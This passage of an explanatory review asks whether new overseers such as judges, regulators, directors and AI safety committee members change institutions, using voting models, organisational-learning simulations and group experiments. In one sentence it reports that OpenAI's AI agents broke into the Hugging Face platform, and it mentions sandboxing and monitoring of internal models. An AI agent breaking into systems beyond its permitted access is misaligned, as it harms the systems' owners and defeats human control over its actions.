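# Do new overseers change institutions, or do institutions absorb them? Evidence from courts, regulators, corporate boards and AI developers

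## What it means for a new overseer to change an institution

An overseer is a person or body formally tasked with checking an institution's conduct or deciding on it, such as a judge, regulator, company director, trustee or outside evaluator. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI developer OpenAI, appointed the researcher Paul Christiano to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a model's release. On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

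Readers commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* disagreed about what would follow from the appointment. One took it as a commitment not to speak frankly about the companies that build advanced AI. Another thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and "talk sense to them at the cost of their public voice". Both were guessing, but political scientists, economists and sociologists have followed newcomers on other bodies for decades, and their evidence bears on what to expect.

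Much of the evidence comes from courts, commissions and company boards. A court panel is a small group of judges, often three on an appeals court, who decide by majority whether a lower court's ruling or an agency's action stands. Their judgment binds the parties, and their published reasons guide judges in later cases. An independent regulatory commission votes on rules for an industry and on whether to bring or settle cases against particular firms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five seats. Under its founding act, the president appoints the members and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms (*Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, National Law Review, 2026). A board of directors hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive and votes on a company's largest decisions, such as mergers. The directors leave daily management to the executives, who also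 supply most of what the directors know about the company.

### Absorption and inertia

Absorption means that a newcomer comes to decide as the existing members or managers do, or keeps different views but has no influence, so that outcomes stay the same. *Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and the "Freshman Effect"* (Scheb and Ailshie, 1985) describes a study by Snyder of the US Supreme Court from 1921 to 1953, in which new justices first joined a "pivotal clique" and only later moved into a more clearly ideological bloc. Snyder called this absorption, and suspected that new justices stayed neutral because they lacked confidence. This sense is narrower than the one used here, because a justice who hesitates for some terms before joining a bloc may still change the court.

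The sociologist Philip Selznick coined the term co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) to describe a harsher process. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *co-optation*, an organisation manages opposition and preserves its stability by giving some power to outsiders chosen for their standing, specialist knowledge or ability to threaten its goals. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) emphasises the benefit to leaders, who gain legitimacy by inviting others to share power while trying to keep entrenched power where it was. Co-optation is a strategy that may fail to result in absorption. *New Organizational Leadership*, which concerns states and international bodies that brought in NGOs and private standard-setters, cites Selznick's point that co-optation can end up shifting leadership from one organisation to another.

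This makes the appointment of a critic hard to interpret. On Selznick's account, an organisation would co-opt a critic because a critic can damage it. The OpenAI Foundation explained its choice by saying that governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". A board would write that whether it wanted to be challenged or only wanted to look as if it did.

Institutional inertia is the tendency of an organisation's rules, routines and staff to keep producing the same decisions when its leaders change. This can happen without anyone resisting the newcomer. Starbuck (1983) argued in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations act unreflectively most of the time and modify their "behavior programs" mainly in small increments that make sense to top managers. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) connect the same stability with reliability and the ability to account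 for past actions, which most people want from an organisation. In their example, a care provider must be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. Managers therefore write down goals and standardise the work, and those goals and habits outlast whoever is in charge.

An overseer can therefore avoid absorption entirely and still change nothing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general of California, who sued OpenAI after a series of safety incidents, alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is a plaintiff's claim, but if it is right, most of the work of changing the company would remain after the members of a safety committee had been won over.

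### Three levels of change

Suppose that five commissioners regulate ferries and have voted 4 to 1 against surprise inspections. A member of the majority retires, and her successor favours the inspections. The proposal fails again, 3 to 2. But the ferry companies repair their pumps, because they know that one more retirement would bring inspectors aboard and the new commissioner has started asking for maintenance logs at hearings.

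Here the new commissioner voted differently from the previous one and the firms changed their conduct, but the commission's decision stayed the same. A researcher who compared the two commissioners' votes would find a complete reversal, while one who counted the commission's rules would find no change and might conclude that the commission had absorbed the newcomer. In other cases, the commissioners adopt the inspections, but the companies learn the inspectors' timetable and the ferries are no safer than before. A member's vote, the body's decision and the conduct of the institution it oversees can each change without the others because different people control them. The member controls one vote, colleagues control the decision, and the overseen institution's managers and staff control its conduct.

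In his statement, Christiano asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and all other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a standard about conduct. Most research on overseers measures votes instead, which is reasonable because votes are on record.

Researchers can compare a newcomer's votes with the predecessor's, to see whether the appointment changed how the holder of that seat votes, or with the newcomer's own votes some years later, to see whether the newcomer drifted. Drift is harder to establish. Scheb and Ailshie followed Sandra Day O'Connor through her first three terms on the Supreme Court, from 1981 to 1983. In her first term she agreed with the court's conservative bloc about 77% of the time on average, and with the liberals Thurgood Marshall and William Brennan less than half the time. Scheb and Ailshie concluded that she had arrived with settled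 views and that the court had not absorbed her, which contradicts Snyder but is consistent with a later study by Heck and Hall.

A rise in a newcomer's agreement with her colleagues is poor evidence of absorption unless the researcher also looks at pairs that do not include her. Their tables show her agreement with the conservative William Rehnquist rising from 81.6% to 91.9% over the three terms. But agreement between Rehnquist and Brennan, who had both sat for years and were ideologically far apart, also rose, from 37.3% of decisions to 49.7%. Much of the court was agreeing more often, perhaps because the mix of cases had changed (the figures include unanimous decisions).

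### Routes to change and routes to absorption

A new overseer changes a body's decisions most directly by replacing a member whose vote is decisive. Under majority rule on a single issue, the decisive vote belongs to the median member, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side. One such replacement would be enough for the ferry commission to approve inspections. A newcomer who is not the median member can still persuade colleagues, but the effect will appear in their votes rather than in the newcomer's own record.

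Newcomers can also set the agenda by getting a question onto the docket, steering what the staff investigate, or drafting the text on which the others vote. They tend to have less opportunity to do this at first. On the Supreme Court, the chief justice or another senior justice assigns the majority opinion, and scholars had long supposed that new justices get less than an equal share. O'Connor did write the fewest majority opinions of the nine in her first term, 13 compared with 19 for Byron White. But she also wrote 12 separate concurrences, more than all but three of her colleagues, and by her third term she ranked fourth in majority opinions.

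Unlike bargaining over votes, bringing information can change what the other members want. A director who knows how a reactor or a loan book goes wrong asks questions that the rest of the board would not have thought of, and the answers may surprise the managers too. An overseer may also have an effect without doing anything, if firms fear what the overseer would do and adjust beforehand, as the ferry companies did. This effect is very hard to study. A committee that has never stopped a product may be powerless, or so credible that nobody brings it a dangerous one, and its minutes would look much the same either way.

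Absorption can begin before the first meeting, when the people who make the appointment choose someone for agreeableness. Such a member never has to conform, so a researcher who looks for drift will find none and may wrongly report independence. Members who arrive with other views still have to learn the group's norms: how much dissent is polite, which questions sound naive. Scheb and Ailshie cite Brennan's view that nothing a new justice has done before, even as a judge elsewhere, is real preparation for the job, and a person who feels that way will take cues from those who have been there longer. (Heck, who studied Brennan's early years, thought that his time on the New Jersey Supreme Court had prepared him rather well.)

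Newcomers also depend on insiders for information, because even generous access has limits. According to ITPro, OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators promise "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. OpenAI's own staff know best what the agreements leave out.

Colleagues may outvote the newcomer, who then has no effect on decisions but has not conformed either. Appointing a second like-minded member helps a newcomer who keeps losing 3 to 2, but does much less for one who has adopted the majority's view.

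Some new overseers neither change an institution nor get absorbed by it, because they resign or are removed. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC, in letters that called their continued service "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", and in June 2026 the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that he had acted lawfully. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reported that the justices overturned a precedent that had allowed Congress to protect members of certain agencies from dismissal at will. The power to remove commissioners probably also influences those who stay, since they can now guess that a dissent might get them fired.

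A critic who takes a seat may also give up the pressure they could exert from outside, and no voting record would show that loss. One LessWrong commenter said that Christiano was writing more softly than he would have if he were not a director. Another found his statement stark compared with his earlier writing, and suggested that the seat may have softened the tone while the nearness of the danger hardened it. Both could be right, but there is no way to compare the statement with the one he would have written without the seat.

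### The selection problem

Every study of new overseers faces a selection problem, because institutions seldom appoint them at random moments. Appointments usually follow a scandal, an election or a lawsuit, when change is often already under way. A change that follows the appointment might therefore have happened without the new overseer.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published ten weeks after Christiano's appointment, describes sandboxes for models under research and close monitoring of models in internal use. The dates alone don't show that the new committee member contributed to these measures. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer before he joined. AI leaders were already warning that progress was outstripping safety when Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment. OpenAI also linked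 its agreements with outside evaluators to commitments it had made in a White House accord. Any of this could have led to tighter safeguards even if someone else had held the seat or it had been empty.

A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let B be the conduct of an institution before the appointment, Y₁ its conduct afterwards, and Y₀ what its conduct would have been in that later period without the appointment. The overseer's effect is Y₁ − Y₀. What anyone can observe is Y₁ − B, and

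Y₁ − B = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₀ − B).

The term Y₀ − B is the change that would have happened without the new overseer. Suppose ferries have about 40 accidents in a normal year. After a terrible year with 60, the minister appoints a strict commissioner, and the next year there are 42, a fall of 18. If the 60 accidents were partly bad luck, and the companies had begun repairs before she arrived, the count might have fallen to 45 without her. In that case, her effect is 3 fewer accidents, and the remaining fall of 15 is Y₀ − B.

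A before-and-after comparison can also understate an overseer's effect. Managers may bring in a respected critic because they are about to do something risky and expect complaints. Conduct would then have got worse without the critic, so a critic who keeps it steady will seem to have made no difference.

Chance assignment helps because a draw by lot is unconnected to scandals, trends or anyone's plans. If the minister drew lots to decide which twenty of forty ports got a new inspector, the two sets of ports would on average be alike in everything else, and researchers could estimate Y₀ from the accidents in the ports without one. They can rarely run such a lottery with regulators or directors, so they look for natural experiments, in which chance or a law, rather than the institution, decides who the overseers are. Courts that draw the judges for each case by lot come close to this.

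Even a properly random draw can show only the effect of the people who were in it, so a lottery among ordinary candidates is a weak guide to what a hand-picked critic would do. The results also may not apply in other settings, since a judge who joins two colleagues for a single case is in a different position from a director who will face the same people for years. Finally, managers at a port that drew no inspector this year may repair their pumps because they could draw one next year. Comparing ports with and without inspectors will then understate what the inspectors achieved.

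## Models of when one new member matters

To estimate what an institution would have done without a new overseer, a researcher needs some idea of how much one member could change. Political scientists, organisation theorists and economists have each built models of this, which leave out different things. Voting models tally votes and assume that members' views stay fixed. A well-known model of organisational learning lets beliefs change but includes no voting. The standard economic model of company boards deals mostly with the bargaining over who gets the seat, which happens before the newcomer arrives.

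### Majority voting and the median member

Suppose a commission has nine members, each of whom prefers a different level of regulation, from 1 (the lightest) to 9 (the strictest). Each member prefers policies closer to her own position. Anyone may propose an alternative to the current policy, and a majority decides between the two. Policy then settles at 5, the middle member's position, even if she has no special powers or talent for persuasion. A proposal to move it to 6 gets only the votes of the members at 6, 7, 8 and 9, so it loses by five to four. A proposal to move it to 4 loses by the same margin.

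Now replace one member at a time, starting from the original nine each time:

| Member who leaves | Member who joins | Positions afterwards | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 6 |

One replacement can move the commission's policy no further than the median member's nearest neighbour on either side. Replacing the strictest member with one of the most lenient moves that seat by eight places but moves policy by only one. Replacing a lenient member with an even more lenient one doesn't change policy. Even if the median member leaves and an extremist takes her seat, policy moves only to the next member along.

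The median's neighbours may be far away, though. If five members sit at 2 and four at 8, replacing one of the five with another 8 moves the median from 2 to 8. In *Shaping Supreme Court Policy Through Appointments*, Cameron, Park and Beim (2009) describe a highly polarised court of this kind as the only exception to the rule that medians shift little. So whether a newcomer with given views matters depends on where the other members sit.

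Terms of office determine how quickly replacements add up. A body with seven seats needs four votes for a majority, so if one seat falls vacant each year, an appointer who starts with no allies takes four years to install a new majority. (The FTC's five seats and seven-year terms produce five vacancies every seven years, so three new members would also take about four years if nobody left early.)

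The order of departures matters too. In a body with seven members at positions 1 to 7, a president might replace one departing member each year with someone at 7. If the members at 1, 2 and 3 leave first, the median goes from 4 to 5, then to 6, then to 7. If the members at 7, 6 and 5 leave first, the median stays at 4 for three years and jumps to 7 in the fourth, when the member at 4 leaves. After three years, that body would have three new members and make the same decisions as before, even though it had not absorbed them.

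Krehbiel used the same logic in *Supreme Court Appointments as a Move‐the‐Median Game* (2007) to work out when an appointment to a court or agency changes policy immediately. Suppose the nine positions on the earlier line are justices, with higher numbers more conservative, and the president is at 8. If a justice at 6, 7, 8 or 9 leaves, the president is replacing someone already on his side of the median, so the median cannot move towards him. Krehbiel calls this a proximal vacancy. If a justice at 1 to 5 leaves, the vacancy is distal, and the median can move as far as 6.

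The Senate may not allow it. If senators reject the nominee, policy stays at the old median, because neither side of the eight-member court has the votes to shift it. A median senator at 4 would refuse any move to the right, so the president can do no better than nominate someone at 5. A median senator at 5.3 would accept a court median of up to 5.6, because that is as far from her position as 5 is. One at 7 would accept a move to 6. Krehbiel tested his model on about four decades of appointments and reported strong support for its two distinctive hypotheses and weak support for a third, about strategic retirements.

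Cameron and Kastellec (2016), in *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, were much less kind to the theory. They began by pointing out that its versions differ on what senators want. A senator may care about where the court ends up or about the nominee herself, perhaps because voters will remember a vote for someone they dislike. With a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the court, a senator at position s votes yes if

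λ|s − m₁| + (1 − λ)|s − n| ≤ |s − m₀|,

where n is the nominee's position, m₀ the old median and m₁ the median if the nominee joins. Take a senator at 6 and a nominee at 9 who would move the median from 5 to 6. If only the court matters (λ = 1), the senator gets exactly the median she wants and votes yes. If only the nominee matters (λ = 0, as in Krehbiel's version), the nominee is three places away and the old median one, so she votes no. She switches at λ = 2/3. Nobody can observe λ, so Cameron and Kastellec looked for predictions that hold whatever its value.

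They took all 46 nominations from 1937 to 2010 and placed presidents, senators, justices and nominees on a common scale, using newspaper editorials from the time to locate the nominees. The version in which senators care only about the median got 68% of individual votes right. When it predicted a no, the senator was about three times as likely to vote yes. Twenty of the 46 nominees would have moved the median farther from the median senator than the old one had been, which every version of the theory rules out, and the Senate confirmed 16 of them. (The measurements are noisy: for only 11 of the 20 was the probability of such a move at least 95%.)

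Senators did nearly always vote, as the theory predicts, for a nominee who was closer to them than the old median was. But presidents also made mistakes in the opposite direction. On the main scale, eight nominees of Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower were clearly on the far side of the old median from the president who chose them, although a second scale, which starts in 1951, shows no clear case. Eisenhower chose William Brennan partly because he wanted a Catholic on the court, and Truman chose Harold Burton because Burton was a Republican.

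These failures concern who gets appointed. Senators deferred to well-qualified nominees and to presidents of their own party, so presidents had more freedom to reshape the court than the theory predicts. The median justice might still control what the court decides.

Cameron and colleagues used Sandra Day O'Connor's arrival to test whether the median justice dictates the content of majority opinions. Potter Stewart, whom she replaced in 1981, had been the median justice, scoring 0.140 on a scale that runs from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). O'Connor scored 0.780, but the median passed to Byron White, who scored 0.176. If the median justice did dictate content, majority opinions should have stayed almost exactly where they were, whoever wrote them.

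The study placed each opinion on a liberal-to-conservative scale according to which colleagues joined it without writing separately. Thurgood Marshall joined about 20% of William Rehnquist's majority opinions in the years before O'Connor arrived, and Warren Burger joined over 90%, so Rehnquist was presumably writing close to Burger's views. By this measure, O'Connor's majority opinions were considerably more conservative than Stewart's. After she arrived, the conservatives and most moderates also wrote more conservative opinions, while some liberals wrote somewhat more liberal ones.

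This evidence comes from a single replacement. The share of decisions that were unanimous also rose from 28% to 37% between the two periods, so a change in the mix of cases could explain some of the shift. Signatures also reveal little about opinions in 5–4 cases, because everyone in the majority has a reason to sign. Still, the median hardly moved, so it cannot explain why liberals and conservatives moved in opposite directions.

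In other models of the court, the opinion's author has more power. At the extreme, each author writes whatever she likes. If the commission's nine members took equal turns writing under this rule, swapping the member at 9 for one at 1 would move one-ninth of the opinions by eight places, an average of 0.89 places per opinion. Under median control, the same swap moves every opinion by one place. These averages are so close that a researcher would have to look at who wrote each opinion to tell the models apart. In another model, the median member of the winning side controls the opinion. In a 5–4 case, that is the member at 3 or at 7. The O'Connor evidence fits neither of these models well. Cameron and colleagues thought it fitted better with models in which authors have influence but must take some account of the other justices.

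Voting models also assume that members differ along a single dimension. A commissioner in the middle on ferry inspections may be at the edge on fares, and when the commission decides both together, no package may beat every alternative. The chair who decides what comes to a vote then has power that a list of members' positions does not reveal. A more serious gap, for overseers appointed for their expertise, is that members in these models never learn from one another.

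### Members learn from the organisation, and it learns from them

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members holds a belief about every fact, recorded as 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organisation has its own set of beliefs, called the "code", which represents the received truth in its procedures, norms and rules. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts at 0 on every fact. Nobody observes reality directly, so members can learn only from the code, and the code only from members.

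In each period, wherever the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member switches to the code's version with probability p₁. This is the rate of socialisation. The code, for its part, adjusts to the better-informed members, meaning those whose beliefs match reality on more of the 30 facts than the code's do. If most of them agree with the code about a fact, the code stays as it is. If most of them disagree, the code stays unchanged for that period with probability

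(1 − p₂)^k,

where p₂ is the rate at which the code learns, and k is the number of better-informed members who disagree with the code about that fact minus the number who don't.

With p₂ = 0.1 and k = 1, the code stays unchanged with probability 0.9, so it has a 10% chance of changing. With k = 5, the probability of no change is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the chance of change rises to 41%. Because k is a margin, eight dissenters and seven supporters of the code give the same chance of change as one dissenter and no supporters. Replacing a well-informed supporter with a well-informed dissenter raises k by two, which increases the chance of change from 10% to 27% if k was 1.

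A high p₁ corresponds to absorption and a low p₂ to institutional inertia. They are separate quantities, and a newcomer's influence depends on a race between them. Take a newcomer who is the only member better informed than the code, who disagrees with it about one fact, and suppose that nothing else changes. The chance that the code adopts her belief before she gives it up, or in the same period, is

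p₂ / [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

With p₂ = 0.1, this comes to 53% if p₁ is also 0.1, but only 11% if p₁ is 0.9.

March ran each version of the full model 80 times. When membership and reality stayed fixed, the members and the code always ended up with identical beliefs, including false ones. Final beliefs were more accurate when members were socialised more slowly, and by far the most accurate when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly. A member who conforms at once gains in the short run, because the code is usually more accurate than her own beliefs. But the code can learn only from members who deviate from it, and quick learners soon stop deviating.

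For any given average rate of learning, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast ones gained most of the knowledge, so individual members have no incentive to be slow. On an oversight board, colleagues would find a director tiresome if she kept asking about something they considered settled, yet those who had conformed long ago would benefit from what she found.

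Turnover also preserves differences among members. March gave each member a probability p₃ of leaving in each period and being replaced by someone with random beliefs. More turnover always lowered the members' average knowledge, since recruits knew less than the people they replaced. Its effect on the code depended on the speed of socialisation. When socialisation was fast (p₁ = 0.9), moderate turnover left the code more accurate after 20 periods than no turnover did. When socialisation was slow, members' beliefs already varied enough to improve the code, and turnover only made it less accurate.

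Newcomers know less than old-timers, but they help because what they know is, in March's words, "less redundant with the code". The code already contains most of what old-timers know. Where a recruit differs from the code, she is usually wrong, but she is occasionally right, and incorporating those beliefs improves the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that a little turnover helps and makes up for overly fast socialisation.

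The case for turnover is stronger when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance, because once all the members agreed with the code, their beliefs could no longer correct it. With one member in ten replaced each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. This result depended on recruits whose beliefs were unrelated to the code, and March warned that turnover would be much less useful if recruits' beliefs were closer to it.

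These results come from a simulation, with no data from any real organisation, and some of its assumptions are generous. The code learns from members who know more than it does, which assumes that the organisation can somehow recognise them and that nobody stands to lose when it does. The model therefore leaves out people such as a manager whose bonus depends on a false belief about safety. It also gives members equal standing and lets them influence one another only through the code. According to March, the general pattern does not depend on having exactly 50 members, but he did not claim that it applies to groups such as a nine-member board whose chair hired the other eight.

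### Bargaining over who gets the seat

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously chosen boards of directors and their monitoring of the CEO*, sought to explain why many boards monitor chief executives effectively even though chief executives help choose the directors. In their model, the quality of monitoring depends on the board's independence. When a seat falls vacant, the existing directors and the chief executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill it. The chief executive's bargaining power comes from how able the directors think he is compared with possible replacements, and they revise that estimate as results come in.

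Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directors expect their chief executive to earn the company $50 million over the next few years and the best available successor to earn it $40 million. Losing him would cost $10 million, so they have a reason to give way when he objects to a prickly candidate for the board. After two bad years, they lower their estimate for him to $38 million. Because they now expect the successor to earn more, he has nothing to bargain with and the candidate gets the seat.

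A successful chief executive therefore gets a less independent board, which monitors him less. The effect should grow over several vacancies, because he will be negotiating with some directors he helped to choose. Researchers have since tried to measure this by counting co-opted directors. Like anyone picked for agreeableness, these directors would not change how they vote over time.

The model also implies which way selection will bias estimates of independent directors' effect. These directors tend to arrive after poor results, so before-and-after comparisons will tend to overstate their effect. Comparisons across companies will understate it, because independent boards will be more common at companies that have been in trouble.

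Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) reviewed the evidence in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and reported that a board's composition is related to its decisions about replacing the chief executive, acquisitions and executive pay, but not to the company's performance. Independent directors may change a board's decisions without affecting performance. Or they may improve performance at companies that were already doing badly, so that the improvement and the poor starting point cancel out in the data.

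Directors and chief executives bargain over pay as well as board seats. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated a related model in which the chief executive dislikes an independent board, and found that most of the surplus from bargaining went into the chief executive's pay. A strong chief executive may therefore accept an independent director in exchange for higher pay, in which case the board's make-up would understate the chief executive's power.

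Hermalin and Weisbach's argument applies only where the person under supervision has a say in choosing the supervisors. This is true of many company boards, but not of a court whose judges a president appoints. The argument also considers how independent directors are, but not what they know. In the model, directors judge a chief executive's ability by past results. If those results came from taking risks that have not yet gone wrong, the board will relax its monitoring when it should monitor more closely.

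### Where the predictions differ

The models disagree most sharply about turnover. In a voting body, new members change nothing unless they shift the median, so the effect of turnover depends on who leaves and who appoints the replacement. In March's model, moderate turnover helps an organisation even when the recruits are random and ill-informed, provided that members conform quickly. On a board with a successful chief executive, turnover weakens oversight because each departure gives the chief executive a chance to bring in a friendlier director.

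The models also imply different timing. A decisive vote matters from the member's first day until someone with her predecessor's views takes the seat. A belief that has entered the code takes longer to have an effect, but can outlast the person who brought it. If the outcome depends on bargaining over seats, board independence should fall after good years and rise after bad ones, whatever any individual director does.

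March's model makes voting records, such as those of judges, hard to interpret. In a pure voting model, members' positions never change, so growing agreement between a newcomer and her colleagues would need some other explanation. In March's model, they converge whether she adopts the organization's code or the code changes to match her views. Rising agreement could therefore mean that the institution has completely absorbed her or that she has completely changed it, and the researcher has to find out whose positions changed.

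A lone safety expert on a board with a secure majority against her would be a fairly good test of the models. If only votes matter, she won't change the board's decisions while that majority lasts. If March is right, she may change them, provided she knows things that aren't in the organisation's rules and routines and is slow to adopt her colleagues' beliefs. If Hermalin and Weisbach are right, a successful chief executive would probably have kept her off the board.

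## Experiments and surveys on how groups treat newcomers

In March's simulation, the modeller sets how fast newcomers conform and how readily the organisation learns from them. Psychologists have tried to observe both by forming small groups, replacing some members and recording what the rest do. Sociologists have sent company directors questionnaires on similar questions.

### How long a planted norm survives

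Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition*, used a visual illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Viewers have no reference point for judging how far it moves. Students who judged it alone estimated a little under 4 inches on average. Jacobs and Campbell seated other students with confederates (people secretly working for the experimenters), who said 15 or 16 inches. After each round of estimates, a new student replaced one member of the group. Once the last confederate had left, everyone in the group was a student who had picked up the high estimates from others and was passing them on in good faith.

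*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes the experiment's six conditions. In two, one or three students judged the light without any confederates, which gave the natural estimate. The other four used groups of two to four people, with one to three confederates at the start. In all four, estimates fell sharply towards the natural estimate. Traces of the planted norm lasted four or five generations after the last confederate left, where a generation means one replacement.

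So the students conformed, but the norm still disappeared. A simplified calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose each newcomer would say 3.8 inches if she were alone, but she hears only her predecessor's estimate and moves three-quarters of the way towards it. If the confederate says 15.5 inches, the first newcomer says 12.6, the fifth says 6.6 and the tenth says 4.5. Anyone who studied one of these newcomers would report that the group had largely absorbed her. Yet after ten newcomers, the estimate is within an inch of what it would have been without the confederate.

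Newcomers can gradually change a group's standard, even if each of them mostly goes along with it, when their own perceptions all favor the same change. New inspectors who can all see the same rust might tighten a lax standard in this way. New commissioners who disagree about what the standard should be would push for different changes, so the standard might not change.

A norm's content also affects how long it lasts. In a later experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, groups faithfully handed down a workable strategy for a task over several generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one. *Norm change over subject generations* found that estimates returned to the natural range faster when the planted norm was more arbitrary. Most routines in real institutions work tolerably well, and few differ as much from what a newcomer would do unprompted as the planted estimate of 15 inches did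 from the natural 4. The quick decay that Jacobs and Campbell found is therefore probably a poor guide to how long an agency's habits will last.

Their groups also had no titles or rules. In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, Zucker (1977) used the same illusion but varied how she described the situation. Some students thought they were just judging the light alongside another person. She told others that they belonged to a model organisation in which members came and went. In a third version, the organisation's longest-serving member also held an office with the title of Light Operator. The light and the task were the same in all three versions.

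Zucker measured how uniformly students passed the high estimate on, whether they kept to it, and how well it withstood someone who tried to change it. All three measures of persistence were higher in the organisational setting than in the personal one, and higher still when the estimate came from an office-holder. In that last condition, students passed the estimate on almost unchanged. Nobody rewarded them for agreeing or punished them for disagreeing. They apparently treated the Light Operator's estimate as part of how the job was done, rather than as another student's opinion.

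Zucker (1987) later defined an institutionalised pattern of action as one that is rule-like and belongs to formal structures that don't depend on particular people. Her earlier experiment used short chains of students and an invented title, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a court or a regulator. The old-timer also held the title in that experiment, whereas a new commissioner holds an office from her first day, so some of the deference may go to her.

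### When a team takes a newcomer's advice

Choi and Levine (2004), in *Minority Influence in Work Teams*, had teams of a commander and two subordinates monitor aircraft in a simulated airspace. Some teams chose their strategy, and the experimenters assigned one to the others. After a shift, the experimenters told each team that it had succeeded or failed, then replaced one subordinate with a confederate who proposed a different strategy for the next shift. The confederate had more influence when the team had been told it had failed, and when it had not chosen its original strategy.

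Because the experimenters decided which teams would be told they had failed, the result doesn't suffer from the selection problem, and failure itself made the teams more receptive. Outside the laboratory, this makes an overseer's own effect harder to isolate, because those appointed after a scandal arrive when colleagues are readiest to listen. The same person appointed in a quiet year might achieve much less. The finding also fits Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, since the bad results that get an independent director onto a board would also make the board more willing to listen to her.

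The finding on chosen strategies suggests that directors will defend a policy they wrote more stubbornly than one a parent company imposed. But the teams in the experiment had little to lose by switching, because they had used their strategy for only one shift and nobody's reputation depended on it.

A group may reject a newcomer's better method if it sees her as an outsider. In *Knowledge Transfer between Groups via Personnel Rotation*, Kane, Argote and Levine (2005) had teams of three fold paper boats and then moved one member to another team. The newcomer brought a folding routine that was either better or worse than her new team's. The researchers had led some pairs of teams to think of themselves as parts of one larger group, and others as separate groups. When the newcomer's routine was better, teams that shared an identity with her were more likely to adopt it, while the others tended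 to keep their own.

Teams that shared an identity with the newcomer still told good routines from bad, so they weren't gullible. Shared identity seems to have made them consider the newcomer's routine on its merits. A follow-up experiment, *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, varied how easily a team could see that the new routine was better, and shared identity mattered most when this was hard to see. This is discouraging for overseers, because their best advice often prevents accidents that nobody will know about, which makes its merits hard to see.

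A short conversation can be enough to make an outsider of someone who missed it. In an experiment by Phlegar, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), reported by Silicon Canals, two people spent five minutes in a text chatroom discussing what makes a good airline pilot while a third watched a nature video. All three then chose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. One team member had information that the team needed and the others lacked. When that person was an original member, 28.7% of teams chose the right applicant, compared with only 15% when it was the newcomer.

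A team choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, so the shared information presumably led teams towards the wrong applicant, and the newcomer seldom corrected this. Her late arrival may not entirely explain the difference, because the original pair had also spent five minutes discussing pilots, and the experiment included no teams that skipped this discussion.

Rink, Kane and colleagues (2013) reviewed 50 years of research on how groups receive newcomers and found that groups use newcomers' knowledge relatively rarely. Unlike March's simulated organisation, real groups seem to need a further reason to listen, such as a recent failure or a sense that the newcomer is one of them.

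### Outsiders who improve decisions without winning arguments

In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?*, Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) found that a group can also benefit from a newcomer who is plainly an outsider. They asked fraternity and sorority members to work out who had committed a fictional murder. Three members of the same house began the discussion, and about five minutes later a fourth person joined them, either from their own house or from another one (Kellogg School of Management, 2009). The newcomer shared the opinion of two, one or none of the original three.

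Groups with a newcomer from another house named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups whose newcomer came from the same house. But they were less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well. Liljenquist told BYU News that the outsiders had not necessarily asked tougher questions, brought new information or held out for a conflicting view.

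The old-timers therefore seem to have changed how they reasoned. Someone who agrees with a stranger against her own friends may feel awkward and recheck the evidence for a mistake. Agreeing with a newcomer who is also a friend is merely pleasant. According to a working-paper version, *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, old-timers who sided with a newcomer from their own group felt validated but performed worse than those who didn't.

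A researcher would miss this effect by counting how many of an outsider's proposals the group adopted, or by asking members whether the outsider had helped, because they would probably say that she had made the meetings worse. But belonging to another student house is a mild difference. The old-timers had nothing to fear from the newcomer, and they all wanted the right answer.

A field experiment in schools, *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?*, tested something similar among people who would go on working together. Some schools received new staff with the same educational background as the existing team, and others received staff with a different one. Both kinds of newcomer led teams to reflect more on their work and goals. But existing members judged the newcomers with a different background to be less competent. If that judgement lasts, such a newcomer may improve the team's thinking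 and still struggle to win support for her proposals.

### How large a committed minority has to be

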